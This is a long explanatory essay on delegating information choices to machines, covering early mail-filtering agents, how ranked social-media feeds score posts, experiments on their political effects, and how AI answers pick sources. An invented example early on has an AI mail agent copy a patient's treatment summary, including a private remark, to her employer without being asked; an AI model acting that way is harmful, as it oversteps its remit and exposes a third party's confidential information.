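# Letting machines choose information sources and recipients, and human control over sharing

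## What people hand over when a machine chooses sources and recipients

Feeds, AI search tools and personal AI agents make choices about information that people used to make themselves. They determine which posts, articles and messages reach someone, and they pass that person's information on to others. They also rank, shorten or rewrite both incoming and outgoing material. Delegation means letting a system make such a choice in a person's place, within limits the person sets or accepts. A selecting system is any automated system that chooses sources, recipients or how information is processed, such as a spam filter or an assistant that answers email.

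The principal of a selecting system is the person or organisation it acts for, and the operator is the company or body that runs it and sets its objective. Sometimes they are the same, as when a hospital runs its own mail filter. With most consumer products they are different, and the operator may want things the principal does not, such as longer visits or more sales.

People delegated these choices to other people long before software could make them. For *Toward Intelligent Message Routing Systems* (1985), Malone, Brobst and colleagues asked office workers how they handled their mail. A secretary to the president of a small company described weeding out anything that looked like a form letter or carried a bulk-mail label, because the president was too busy to look at it all. The president could not easily tell whether any of those letters had mattered.

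### Sources, recipients and processing

The choice of sources determines which accounts, websites, colleagues or databases can get information to a person. The choice of recipients determines who receives the information that goes out. Processing covers everything in between. A system may put items in order, cut some of them, condense ten pages into a paragraph, or infer something nobody wrote down, such as that a customer whose shopping habits have changed is pregnant.

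Mistakes in choosing sources, choosing recipients and processing information differ in how easily people can notice or undo them. A person who never receives an item has no reason to look for it, so a bad choice of sources can go unnoticed for years. People may notice a message to the wrong recipient within the hour, but nobody can reliably take it back. Bad processing is hard to notice because a summary with a missing condition reads just as smoothly as one that includes it.

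A machine can also choose a source and a recipient in one act. When a mail system routes a message from one employee to another, it chooses a recipient for the first and a source for the second. Malone and colleagues treated these choices together as the "message routing" problem, which they defined as getting information to everyone who would value it without disturbing those who would not. Their definition covers the interests of readers but leaves out the person the message is about, who may object to the transfer even if every recipient finds it useful. A later theory, contextual integrity, adds the missing test, which is whether a flow of information fits the norms of the setting the information came from.

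### One person's day with three selecting systems

This invented example involves all three choices. Bridget, who runs a small physiotherapy practice, has ten minutes before work to look at a social media app. The accounts she follows have posted about 300 items since the previous evening. A recommender system, which is software that selects or orders items by predicting how a user will respond to them, shows her forty, including several from accounts she does not follow.

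The prediction often relies on similarities between users. MIT News described an early case, a music service called HOMR. Users filled in a survey, and the software compared their profiles, found each user's "nearest neighbors" and recommended music based on what those people liked. Present-day feeds depend less on surveys and more on engagement, meaning behaviour that the operator can measure, such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. In Bridget's feed, a council notice about roadworks outside her practice is so far down the list that she does not reach it.

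At lunch she asks a search assistant about exercise after a particular knee operation. The assistant runs on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write, summarise and answer questions. It runs several searches, opens a dozen pages and writes three paragraphs using four of them. An AI answer is a text like this, which a language model writes from sources the system itself retrieved and chose. One of the four pages limited its advice to patients under sixty, but the answer omits that limit.

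In the afternoon, her mail is handled by an AI agent, a language model that uses tools, such as email, to take actions over several steps. An insurer has asked for the dates of a patient's treatment. The agent searches the mailbox, finds the notes, writes a summary and sends it to the insurer, with a copy to the patient's employer, whose address appears earlier in the thread. The summary gives the dates, but it also repeats the patient's remark about sleeping badly since her divorce.

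The feed chose Bridget's sources and their order, and the assistant chose sources and processed them. Within a minute, the mail agent chose sources, processed them and chose recipients. Of these, only the choice of recipients sent anything outside the practice that she cannot recover. Her lunchtime question also sent information out, to the assistant's operator, though she probably did not think of it as sharing.

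### Delegation against tools, advice and defaults

People can use software without handing over a choice. If Bridget searches her mailbox for the word "insurer", opens a message and forwards it to a colleague, she chooses the message and the recipient, and the program carries out her commands. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built her work on software agents around the contrast between this kind of use, which designers call direct manipulation, and delegation. She wrote in *Intelligent Software* that nothing happens under direct manipulation until a person gives a command. When people delegate, the software starts some of the work itself.

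People who write a rule for software to follow delegate only a small part of the choice. Maes gave the example of an executive who writes a rule that forwards every message containing the word "meeting" to an assistant. The executive has chosen the recipient and the criterion, but she leaves the software to apply them to messages she has not read, and one of those may concern a meeting with a divorce lawyer. She can at least predict what the software will do.

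A person who takes advice still makes the choice. If the agent had shown Bridget a draft and proposed a recipient, and she had read both before sending, she would have made the decision with help, provided she really considered the proposal and could have turned it down. A person who approves forty drafts in a row without reading them has in practice delegated the choice, even if she had to confirm each one. Similarly, Bridget can reject the AI's advice about the exercises, but she delegated the choice of sources, because she cannot weigh the eight pages that the system opened and left out.

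When someone else imposes a default, the user has not delegated the choice. Suppose the operator of the social media app had ranked Bridget's feed from the day she installed it, without telling her or offering an alternative. The operator would have made the choice, and Bridget would not have set any limits or, in any serious sense, accepted any. Many real products fall between delegation and an imposed default. A user may know that an app ranks posts and dislike it, but put up with it because her friends are there. How far she has accepted the arrangement depends on whether she knew about it and what she would have lost by refusing.

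### Which functions a system takes over, and how far

Comparing these products requires finer categories than "automated" and "manual". In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each function to a different degree.

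The degrees follow a scale that Sheridan had earlier developed with Verplank. At the bottom, the computer gives no help. Higher up, it narrows the options or suggests one. Above that, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At the next level it acts unless the person objects in time, and at the one after that it acts without asking and reports afterwards. At the top, it acts and ignores the person. The table places four familiar systems on this grid, based on how people usually use them.

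| System | Acquiring | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Low: takes whatever mail arrives | High: scores each message | High: inbox or junk folder | High: moves the message without asking, but the person can move it back |
| Ranked feed | High: gathers candidate posts, often from accounts the user does not follow | High: predicts the user's response | High for what to show and in what order; the user decides what to open | Displays the result; some apps also start the next video |
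| AI answer | High: runs searches and picks pages | High: combines and condenses them | Usually low: the reader decides what to do | Little beyond displaying the text |
| Personal agent | High: reads mail, files and websites | High: summarises and infers | Varies with the limits the person sets | Varies, up to sending without review |

A spam filter scores high on action but causes little alarm, because its action is small and the person can reverse it. An AI answer barely acts. It influences the user through the grid's two left-hand functions, where the user sees the least of the work. The grid doesn't measure consequences, so a high level in one cell is not necessarily worse than a low level in another.

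Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, built levels directly into a mail program. Their software recorded what a user did with each message, along with features such as the sender, the copy list and the words in the subject line. When a new message arrived, the program looked up the most similar past situations, five for example, predicted an action from them and computed its confidence:

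confidence = [1 − (d₁/n₁) ÷ (d₂/n₂)] × (n₁ + n₂)/N

Here N is the number of past cases compared. Of those within a maximum distance, n₁ led to the predicted action and n₂ to some other action. d₁ is the distance from the new message to the closest agreeing case, and d₂ is the distance to the closest disagreeing case. If four of five cases agree, the nearest at a distance of 0.2, and one disagrees, at 0.5, the bracket comes to 1 − 0.05/0.5, or 0.9. Since all five cases are within range, the confidence is also 0.9.

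The user then set two thresholds for each kind of action. The program offered a suggestion when its confidence was above the "tell-me" threshold. When its confidence was above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and kept a record the user could inspect. Maes and Kozierok expected users to set the do-it threshold higher for actions that are harder to reverse. For example, if Bridget set hers at 0.8 for filing a message and 0.95 for sending it to an insurer, a program with a confidence of 0.9 in each action would file the message but only suggest sending it.

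This design is sensible, and many current questions about standing permissions (approvals given once that cover later actions) still concern it. Its weakness is that the confidence number measures only resemblance to past habit. If Bridget has always sent insurers more than they asked for, the software's confidence that she wants to do so again will keep rising. Maes saw the problem and asked whether agents should automate their owners' bad habits or teach better ones, and who would define "better" if they taught.

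The grid is useful for describing a product, but much less useful for predicting how well its user will supervise it. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with an earlier critic, Kaber, that models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions can fail to match what people do in real settings. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, someone with a good spam filter no longer sorts mail but now has to check the junk folder, which she may never do.

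### How filtering agents began

The early work responded to email overload. Malone and his colleagues at MIT interviewed about fifty people on how they filtered information and identified three approaches. Cognitive filtering matches the content of a message to the reader's needs. Social filtering goes by who sent or recommended the message. One participant attended to a message from his group leader's secretary because she would only have written on the leader's behalf. Economic filtering considers how much effort a message takes, such as the time needed to read a long one or the work the sender put into it.

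Their prototype, the Information Lens, relied mainly on the content of messages. Computers of the time could not understand ordinary prose, so Malone, Grant and Turbak (1986), in *The information lens*, gave senders partly structured templates. A seminar announcement had separate fields for time, place, topic and speaker, and a reader could write a rule that showed all seminars from her own department except those on Tuesdays. By 1987, when *Intelligent information-sharing systems* presented the prototype to a wider computing readership, its designers wanted it to support groups as well as individuals. A sender could release a message to anyone interested, and a server worked out who that was, so software was already choosing recipients as well as sources. The Lens filtered mail already on its way to a person and, according to Brandeis University's course notes *The Information Lens*, also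 found useful messages that would not otherwise have reached them.

*How do experienced Information Lens users use rules?* (Mackay, Malone and colleagues, 1989) found that office staff without much computer experience could write such rules. The study followed the system at a company for eighteen months and reported on 13 users. All 13 had volunteered, so the finding shows that the task was possible but is little evidence of how many people would choose to do it.

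At Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, Goldberg, Nichols and colleagues (1992) developed Tapestry, a mail system in which people recorded their reactions to documents and other people's filters used those reactions. They named this method collaborative filtering. A user who had no time for a busy newsgroup could ask for every document to which Smith, Jones or O'Brien had replied. Smith replied for his own reasons, but his replies also determined which documents a colleague received. The use of engagement to select content started with Tapestry, where users named the people whose behaviour would count.

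Tapestry also separated the choice of sources from processing. A first set of filters selected documents for the user's "little box", and a second program, the appraiser, sorted them by priority. Users could write both, and the original document stayed in the store, so a mistaken filter could waste their time but not lose the document. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) extended collaborative filtering to internet news.

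Maes then put trust at the centre in "Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload" (Communications of the ACM, 1994). The article posed two problems, which Brandeis University's *Agents*, another set of course notes, summarises as competence (how an agent acquires the knowledge to help) and trust (how to make a user comfortable with delegating to it). Rules that users write themselves are only as trustworthy as the users' own skill. With systems that experts build in advance, the worry is that somebody else programmed them and the user may not know their limits. Maes preferred software that began with little ability and improved by watching its user, who would meanwhile learn how it reached its decisions.

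Today's agents largely reverse that order. A language model can draft, search and send on the first day, before its user has any idea where it fails. Maes and Kozierok had advised against this, citing the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's argument that a highly capable agent would leave people feeling that they had lost control and understanding. The design researcher Donald Norman, in *How Might People Interact with Agents*, also expected the main difficulties to be social rather than technical.

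### Why people delegate anyway

Nobody can read or route everything by hand. The user in *A Tour Through Tapestry* (1993) arrived one morning to find more than 80 documents in a single folder, after the system had searched all night for interesting articles. Researchers had to cope with excess before computers helped them filter it. In the experience of Malone and coauthors, almost no researchers scanned every relevant journal, and most read what colleagues recommended. People who refuse to delegate to software still don't see everything available. They read what friends or editors select, or whatever happens to be on top of the pile.

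Maes predicted that agents would give almost anyone the kind of support staff that only a privileged few could afford. That is a strong argument for delegation in a practice like Bridget's, which has no receptionist, because an agent that correctly answers thirty routine messages frees an hour for patients.

In a 1995 remark that Elon University preserves, Maes said that anyone who delegates, to a human or a program, gives up some accuracy, but that delegation was the only way to cope with the amount of work. The second claim is too strong, because Malone and colleagues had already described another way. They suggested reducing the number of messages by charging senders for the time readers would spend on them. Senders would pay more for long messages and for messages with many recipients, plus a surcharge when a recipient marked something as junk. Senders of valuable information would be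 paid, so that the charges didn't discourage them. But Malone and colleagues noticed that senders might then label irrelevant messages with topics that paid well, and they proposed paying editors to filter those out, which meant that someone would still be choosing on the reader's behalf.

Bridget's message to the insurer illustrates the conditions a delegated choice should meet. Human oversight requires that she be able to notice and understand what the agent is doing, and to stop or correct it. Accountability requires an identifiable party who will explain why the employer received a copy and answer for the consequences. Preventing manipulation requires that no outsider, seller or operator secretly steer the agent's choice for their own ends. Autonomy requires that the choice serve aims Bridget would endorse on reflection, and she might not endorse getting a quicker reply from an insurer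 if it meant losing a patient's confidence.

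## How ranked feeds select what people see, and what experiments find

To select posts, the software behind a feed like Bridget's gathers candidates, predicts how the user will respond to each one, multiplies every prediction by a weight, adds up the results and filters the list. Since 2020, researchers have changed these steps for thousands of real users and measured the effects on their reading, habits and political views.

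### How a feed arrives at its order

X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its "For You" feed, and the accompanying notes, xAI's *X algorithm*, describe the process. One part of the software retrieves posts from accounts the user follows, and another finds posts from the rest of the platform. The software attaches information to each candidate, such as its language and how many people have already responded to it. A model based on Grok, xAI's language model, then estimates the probability that this user will respond in each of several ways, for instance by liking or replying. The score of a post is a weighted sum of those probabilities:

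score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)

Each p is the predicted probability of one kind of response, and each w is the weight the operator gives that response. Filters remove unsuitable posts, such as ones the user has already seen, and the app shows the rest with the highest scores first.

Suppose Bridget's app counts only likes and replies. Post A is the council's notice about roadworks outside her practice. The model estimates a 0.10 chance that she will like it and a 0.01 chance that she will reply. Post B is a stranger's complaint about cyclists, which she is less likely to like but more likely to reply to. A like has a weight of 1.

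| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply has weight 10 | Score if a reply has weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: council notice | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.105 |
| B: complaint about cyclists | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.08 |

With a reply weight of 10, the complaint scores higher than the notice, 0.65 to 0.20. With a reply weight of 0.5, the notice scores higher, 0.105 to 0.08. If a reply counts as much as a like, the two posts tie at 0.11. Bridget's habits, the posts and the predictions are the same in all three cases.

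The weights are therefore an editorial decision. An engineer can check a prediction against what Bridget does next and correct the model if she replies less often than predicted, but no such check can show that a reply is worth ten likes. The operator may test which weights keep people in the app longest, but it has then already decided that time in the app is the goal. A high score does not mean that Bridget would be glad, on reflection, to have seen the post, since people also reply to things that annoy them.

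Weights can also be negative. The helloai newsletter article *X just open sourced its algorithm* cites a leaked file from Twitter's older system in which a user's report of a post counted about −369, and a reply that the author then engaged with counted +75. By these second-hand figures, a predicted 1% chance of a report would have cancelled out a predicted chance of almost 5% of such a reply. X has since dropped its hand-designed features and uses one model to make the predictions, but people still have to set the weights.

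Facebook's 2018 update, "Meaningful Social Interactions", suggests what a change in ranking can do at scale. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, interpret it as giving more weight to active responses and increasing personalisation. To study its effects, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, obtained lists of the pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed and analysed 193 million posts from a sample of those pages and groups. From 2012 to 2023, politics made up 18% of what these people could have seen. The update sharply raised the political share by reducing the visibility of non-political posts. This finding is indirect, because the data cover what the followed pages published, not the feeds people saw.

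### What a higher position does

*The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a post's position in a feed affects how often people choose it. The study showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of r/popular, Reddit's feed of trending posts. For each screenshot of ten posts, participants had two minutes to pick one to three that they wanted to read more about. The researchers rotated the same ten posts through the ten positions, so a post appeared at the top for some people and near the bottom for others, but with the same neighbours. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place lowered its odds of selection by about 40%. If 30% of people would pick a post at the top, roughly 20% would pick it in those lower positions.

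Participants rarely named position as a reason for their choices, and they did not rate posts as more relevant, trustworthy or well made when they appeared higher up. Position seems to have affected whether people gave a post their attention, but not what they thought of it. The size of the effect may be different in a live feed, where people scroll through far more than ten posts.

Position also affects the next round of ranking, because a post that gets more clicks looks more popular. D'Ignazi and colleagues built a simple news platform to study this loop. They sorted users into left, centre and right groups and kept a separate popularity count for each article in each group. A plain click added 1 to the count in the reader's own group. If the reader also "highlighted" the article, which stood in for liking or sharing it, the count went up by 1 + η instead. The other two groups' counts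 went up by the same amount multiplied by (1 − λ), so at λ = 1 each group's ranking depended only on its own members' activity. At η = 100, the highest setting, one highlight counted as much as 101 plain clicks.

People clicked more on articles near the top and on articles close to their own views, and those with more extreme views highlighted more often. A ranking that rewarded highlights therefore moved the articles those readers favoured up the list, where moderate readers came across them. D'Ignazi and colleagues found that a ranking combining strong personalisation with a strong reward for highlights led to more extreme and more divided reading than a neutral ranking did. They tested the two features separately only in simulations, not in the human experiment. The experiment also measured what people clicked on, not whether their opinions changed.

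### The 2020 studies on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to run experiments on the live feeds. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a sample of consenting users to a chronological feed, which shows posts from newest to oldest. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there. Compared with Meta's ranked feed, the chronological feed showed users more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook.

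Despite these changes, the researchers detected no effect on opinions about issues or on affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Teams in the same collaboration also removed reshared posts from some users' feeds and showed others fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. Neither change altered political attitudes, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a podcast interview with Andrew Guess. Garcia (2023) writes in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, a commentary on the studies, that the results show the limits of changing feeds as a way to depolarise people.

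The participants in these experiments were already using the ranked feed before the researchers changed it, so the experiments tested the effects of removing ranking. To test the effects of introducing it, researchers needed people who had not been using a ranked feed.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X had such people, because in 2023 it let users choose between the ranked "For You" tab and a chronological "Following" tab. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without the company's cooperation. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. The final survey had 4,965 participants. About three quarters of the recruits had been on the ranked feed before the study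 and the rest on the chronological one, so the researchers could compare switching with staying put in both directions.

Of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed ended the study with more conservative views on several questions than those who stayed. Among those who switched, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed, and 40.9% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33.4%. People who switched were also more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans care about, such as immigration and crime. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

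Switching the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect. Among the 3,759 people who started on the ranked feed, those who moved to the chronological one held much the same opinions at the end as those who stayed. The difference on the Trump question was one percentage point, well within chance. This group was three times the size of the one in which switching the algorithm on had an effect, so a shortage of participants cannot explain the contrast.

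The accounts people follow are part of the explanation. The ranked feed contained more conservative posts and more posts by political activists than the chronological feed, while the share of posts from news organisations was 11.3%, compared with 26.7%. Some people who switched to the ranked feed began following the kinds of accounts it promoted. At the end of the study, 11.7% of those who had switched followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed.

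Suppose a user has a chronological feed of posts from the 100 accounts she follows. She turns on the ranked feed, sees posts by five activists she had never heard of, and follows them. When she turns it off again, she still follows the activists, and every new post of theirs appears in her chronological feed. Someone who has used the ranked feed for years already follows accounts she found through it before an experiment begins. If researchers switch off her ranking, they stop future suggestions, but she still follows those accounts.

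Gauthier and colleagues found signs of this in people's feeds. They compared the chronological tabs of people who had switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one with those of people who had never switched. Conservative accounts supplied 9 percentage points more of the posts for those who had switched, a 60% increase. Switching the algorithm off produced no significant similar change. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from the minority of participants who ran a browser extension.

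The two groups may also have differed from the start. The ranked feed is X's default, so users on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were slightly older, better educated and more active. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these kinds of differences, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured. A desire for control, for example, might make people both choose a chronological feed and react differently to a ranked one. Nobody yet knows how much of the asymmetry comes from followed accounts and how much from unmeasured traits.

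### What the asymmetry means for the earlier null results

The experiment on X makes the Facebook and Instagram results less reassuring than they first seemed. Those results are evidence that turning off the ranking for a limited period does not change people's opinions, but they don't show whether the ranking had already changed them. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, drew this distinction in *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), a collection of expert reactions from Science Media Centre Spain.

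The result on X does not prove that Facebook's ranking had changed anyone's politics, though, because Facebook had different content, users and algorithms. Gauthier and colleagues ask for tests of activation on other platforms. Their explanation does fit some earlier experiments in which people left Facebook. Leaving removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking, and in 2018 it reduced political polarisation. A similar experiment in 2020 suggested that leaving lowered support for Trump, but the effect missed the researchers' preset significance threshold.

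The asymmetry appeared in only some outcomes. Switching the ranked feed on or off had no detectable effect on affective polarisation or on which party people identified with. For those outcomes, the experiment on X supports the earlier null results. Party identity and feelings about the parties are hard to change, and seven weeks may be too short.

Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that X's algorithm promoted highly engaging political posts, which in this setting happened to be more conservative. In the experiment, Democrats' views barely changed, and Republicans and independents accounted for most of the shift. These results do not show that ranked feeds push people to the right everywhere.

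Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, examined feeds that other researchers had collected from Twitter users in February 2023. Ranking the feed raised the visibility of right-leaning accounts more than that of left-leaning ones. This advantage disappeared once the analysis controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, its verification status, and whether the platform's owner, Elon Musk, had replied to it or reposted it. The analysis is descriptive, so it cannot show whether anyone tuned the system to favour one side.

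### Changing the ranking of particular posts

Turning a whole algorithm on or off changes many things at once, including the mix of topics, the popularity of the posts and the share from strangers. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the ranking of only one kind of content on X. *Science* published the experiment in 2025. A browser extension intercepted each participant's For You feed and reordered it before it appeared. To choose which posts to move, the researchers used a language model to check every political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four counted as hostile. About one post in ten met that test before the researchers intervened.

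The study had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with feeds left unchanged for the first three days. In one arm, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut participants' exposure to them by 91% compared with a control group. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

Participants rated how warmly they felt towards people in the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Both results only just reached statistical significance. The 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to nothing or about twice the estimate. Surveys inside the feed also recorded four- to five-point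 changes in anger and sadness out of 100, but these had disappeared by the final survey.

About three quarters of the participants reported that the extension had no effect on their experience of X, so they were unlikely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But this is worrying for user oversight, because people may not notice a change in ranking that shifts their feelings. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of the effect to about three years of rising hostility between the American parties. However, the last survey came a day after the experiment ended, and the difference may have faded within weeks.

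Political posts attracted more engagement than non-political ones, but hostile political posts did not attract more than other political posts. A feed that ranks by engagement may therefore show people more hostility simply because it shows them more political posts.

A later experiment ran for six months and covered three platforms. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, studied 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. Participants kept the platforms' own ranking or received one of five alternatives:

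- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones in which people or groups took positions not usually associated with their side.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
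- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 credible news sources with a range of political leanings.

Taken together, the five rankers reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. On a bell curve, that moves a person from the 50th percentile to the 51st. The gap between people's warmth towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues describe this as similar to Piccardi's 2.1 degrees, but Piccardi's figure is the increase in warmth towards the other party, whereas part of the 1.5 degrees came from people cooling towards their own. Only Add News and the version of Uprank Bridging that also moved toxic posts down had significant effects individually.

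The rankers barely affected how long people stayed. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by about 19 seconds on X. The increase on X suggests that the platform's own ranking was not maximising the time desktop users spent there, so a less divisive feed need not always cost an operator money. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of two rankers, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Add News was also one of the two rankers that reduced polarisation, but it did not measurably improve people's knowledge of the news.

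### Which outcomes moved, and for whom

The experiments differ in length, platform and year, so the table is useful for comparing kinds of outcome rather than for deciding which change to a feed works best. A dash means the outcome was not among the experiment's main results.

| Outcome | Ranking off, Facebook and Instagram | Ranking on, X | Ranking off, X | Fewer hostile posts, X | Five rankers, three platforms |
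|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people saw | More political and untrustworthy posts | More conservative and activist posts, less news | More news | 91% fewer hostile posts | More constructive posts or news, depending on the ranker |
| How much they used the platform | Substantially less | More than those who stayed on the chronological feed | No significant change | No significant change | Seconds a day less or more |
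| Opinions on issues | No detectable change | More conservative | No significant change | — | — |
| Affective polarisation | No detectable change | No significant change | No significant change | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party | Gap 1.5 degrees smaller |
| Party identification | No detectable change | No significant change | No significant change | — | — |

Researchers can easily change what people see, often by large amounts. Changes in use are smaller and depend on the platform. In one experiment, opinions on current issues moved by a few percentage points, but only when people switched feeds in one direction. Affective polarisation changed only when researchers ranked posts by their content, and then by one or two degrees on a 100-degree scale. Party identification did not change. The claim that algorithms do or do not affect politics is too vague to test against these results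 unless it specifies an outcome.

Small average effects can still matter on a large platform. Laspra cites a Pew Research Center estimate that 21% of American adults use X, which comes to about 54 million people. Multiplying the experimental effect by that number could overstate the total, because Gauthier and colleagues studied only people who used X at least several times a month, and they expect weaker effects among occasional users.

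The participants were unusual in other ways. All of them were volunteers, and the teams led by Gauthier, Piccardi and Stray recruited theirs through survey companies. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds contained at least 5% political or social content, and told them to use X only through its website. Stray and colleagues could not alter feeds on phones, where most social media use happens, so their participants probably also saw much unaltered content. Of the 17,095 people who installed their extension, 9,386 met the conditions for the final analysis, and the last survey received 3,739 responses. The researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the groups.

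All five experiments in the table took place in the United States, most of them around an election. The feeds have also changed since. X has replaced its 2023 algorithm with a new system, whose code it released in January 2026. Musk promised to release the code again every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). An operator can also change a feed during an experiment without telling the researchers. The size and political direction of the effects on X are therefore findings about the summer of 2023. The finding that a ranking's effects persist through the accounts people follow is more likely to hold for later feeds, because it depends only on people keeping the accounts they have found.

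### Whether ranked feeds create filter bubbles

The internet activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" around 2010. He argued that personalised ranking shows people more and more of what they already agree with and hides what would challenge them, leaving them isolated and society divided. His argument combines a claim about what people see with a claim about how it affects them, and the evidence for each is different.

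On X in 2023, conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political content in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their ranked ones. If ranking hid opposing views, as Pariser claimed, that share should have fallen. For Republicans and independents, the conservative share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%, which fits his claim a little better. Both groups saw mainly their own side in either feed, and the algorithm favoured activists from the user's own side.

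Efstratiou and colleagues also measured how far people who saw the same accounts shared the same politics, using 188 left-leaning and 188 right-leaning participants. A score of 0 means no relation between the accounts people saw and their politics, and 1 means complete separation. The chronological feeds scored 0.15 and the ranked feeds 0.06, so the chronological feeds were more divided. But the ranked feeds drew on about half as many accounts, roughly 11,800 against 22,900. Musk's posts reached 94 of the 376 participants in the chronological feed and 179 in the ranked one. The ranked feeds thus showed less separation between political camps but more concentration on a few prominent accounts, a problem that the idea of a filter bubble does not cover.

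Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, modelled how Italian Twitter users saw and retweeted politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. When they simulated a chronological feed for everyone, users spread their retweets over more sources and the audiences of different camps overlapped more. The first result agrees with the American feeds, but the second does not. The American feeds deserve more weight because Efstratiou and colleagues measured posts that real people could see, whereas the Italian model tends to overestimate segregation even when it reproduces the ordinary feed. Still, as Pisani and colleagues point out, an experiment that changes a few thousand feeds cannot show how public debate would change if everyone's feed changed at once.

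A ranked feed can produce something like a filter bubble if its operator sets it up that way. In the news experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues, strong personalisation combined with a large reward for active responses drove left-leaning and right-leaning readers towards different articles. Because the choice of weights can have this effect, each feed needs to be checked separately.

The claim that bubbles make people hostile has weaker support. Showing Facebook users fewer posts from like-minded sources did not change their attitudes. Giving people more content from the other party reduced polarisation in some experiments and increased it in others. The clearest effects came from moving hostile posts up or down the feed, which suggests that the tone of political content matters more than which side it comes from.

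The experiment on X complicates the conclusion some researchers draw from results like these, that people mostly build their own bubbles through the accounts they choose to follow. People who had used the ranked feed for seven weeks followed different accounts from those who had not, and those accounts then filled their chronological feeds. A long-time user's list of followed accounts therefore partly reflects what the algorithm once showed her, so a chronological feed built from that list does not show what she would have chosen without the algorithm.

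## AI answers that pick and merge sources

An AI answer gives people a single text, whereas a ranked feed leaves them to choose among separate posts. The most widely seen example is Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears above the ordinary results on many search pages. Google said in July 2025 that AI Overviews had more than two billion users, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026).

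### From one question to one text

When Bridget asks about exercise after a knee operation, the system usually turns her question into several narrower searches, perhaps one about the first six weeks and another about squats. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe the usual process in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*. The system searches the web or a stored collection of documents, ranks the results and passes the most relevant texts to a language model, which writes one answer from them and links to some of the pages. A source can drop out at any of these steps.

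| Step | How a source drops out | What Bridget usually sees of this |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the question | None of the new searches contains the terms that would find it | Nothing |
| Retrieving pages | It ranks too low, or its publisher has blocked search engines from using it | Nothing |
| Choosing what to read | The system finds the page but passes other texts to the model | Nothing |
| Writing | The model ignores the page, or uses its advice without the conditions | A fluent text with no visible gap |
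| Citing | The model draws on the page but links to others | The other links |
| Displaying | The app hides the link behind a button | The button |

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center report that in April 2025 a desktop Overview showed at most three sources until the user clicked for more, and a phone might show none.

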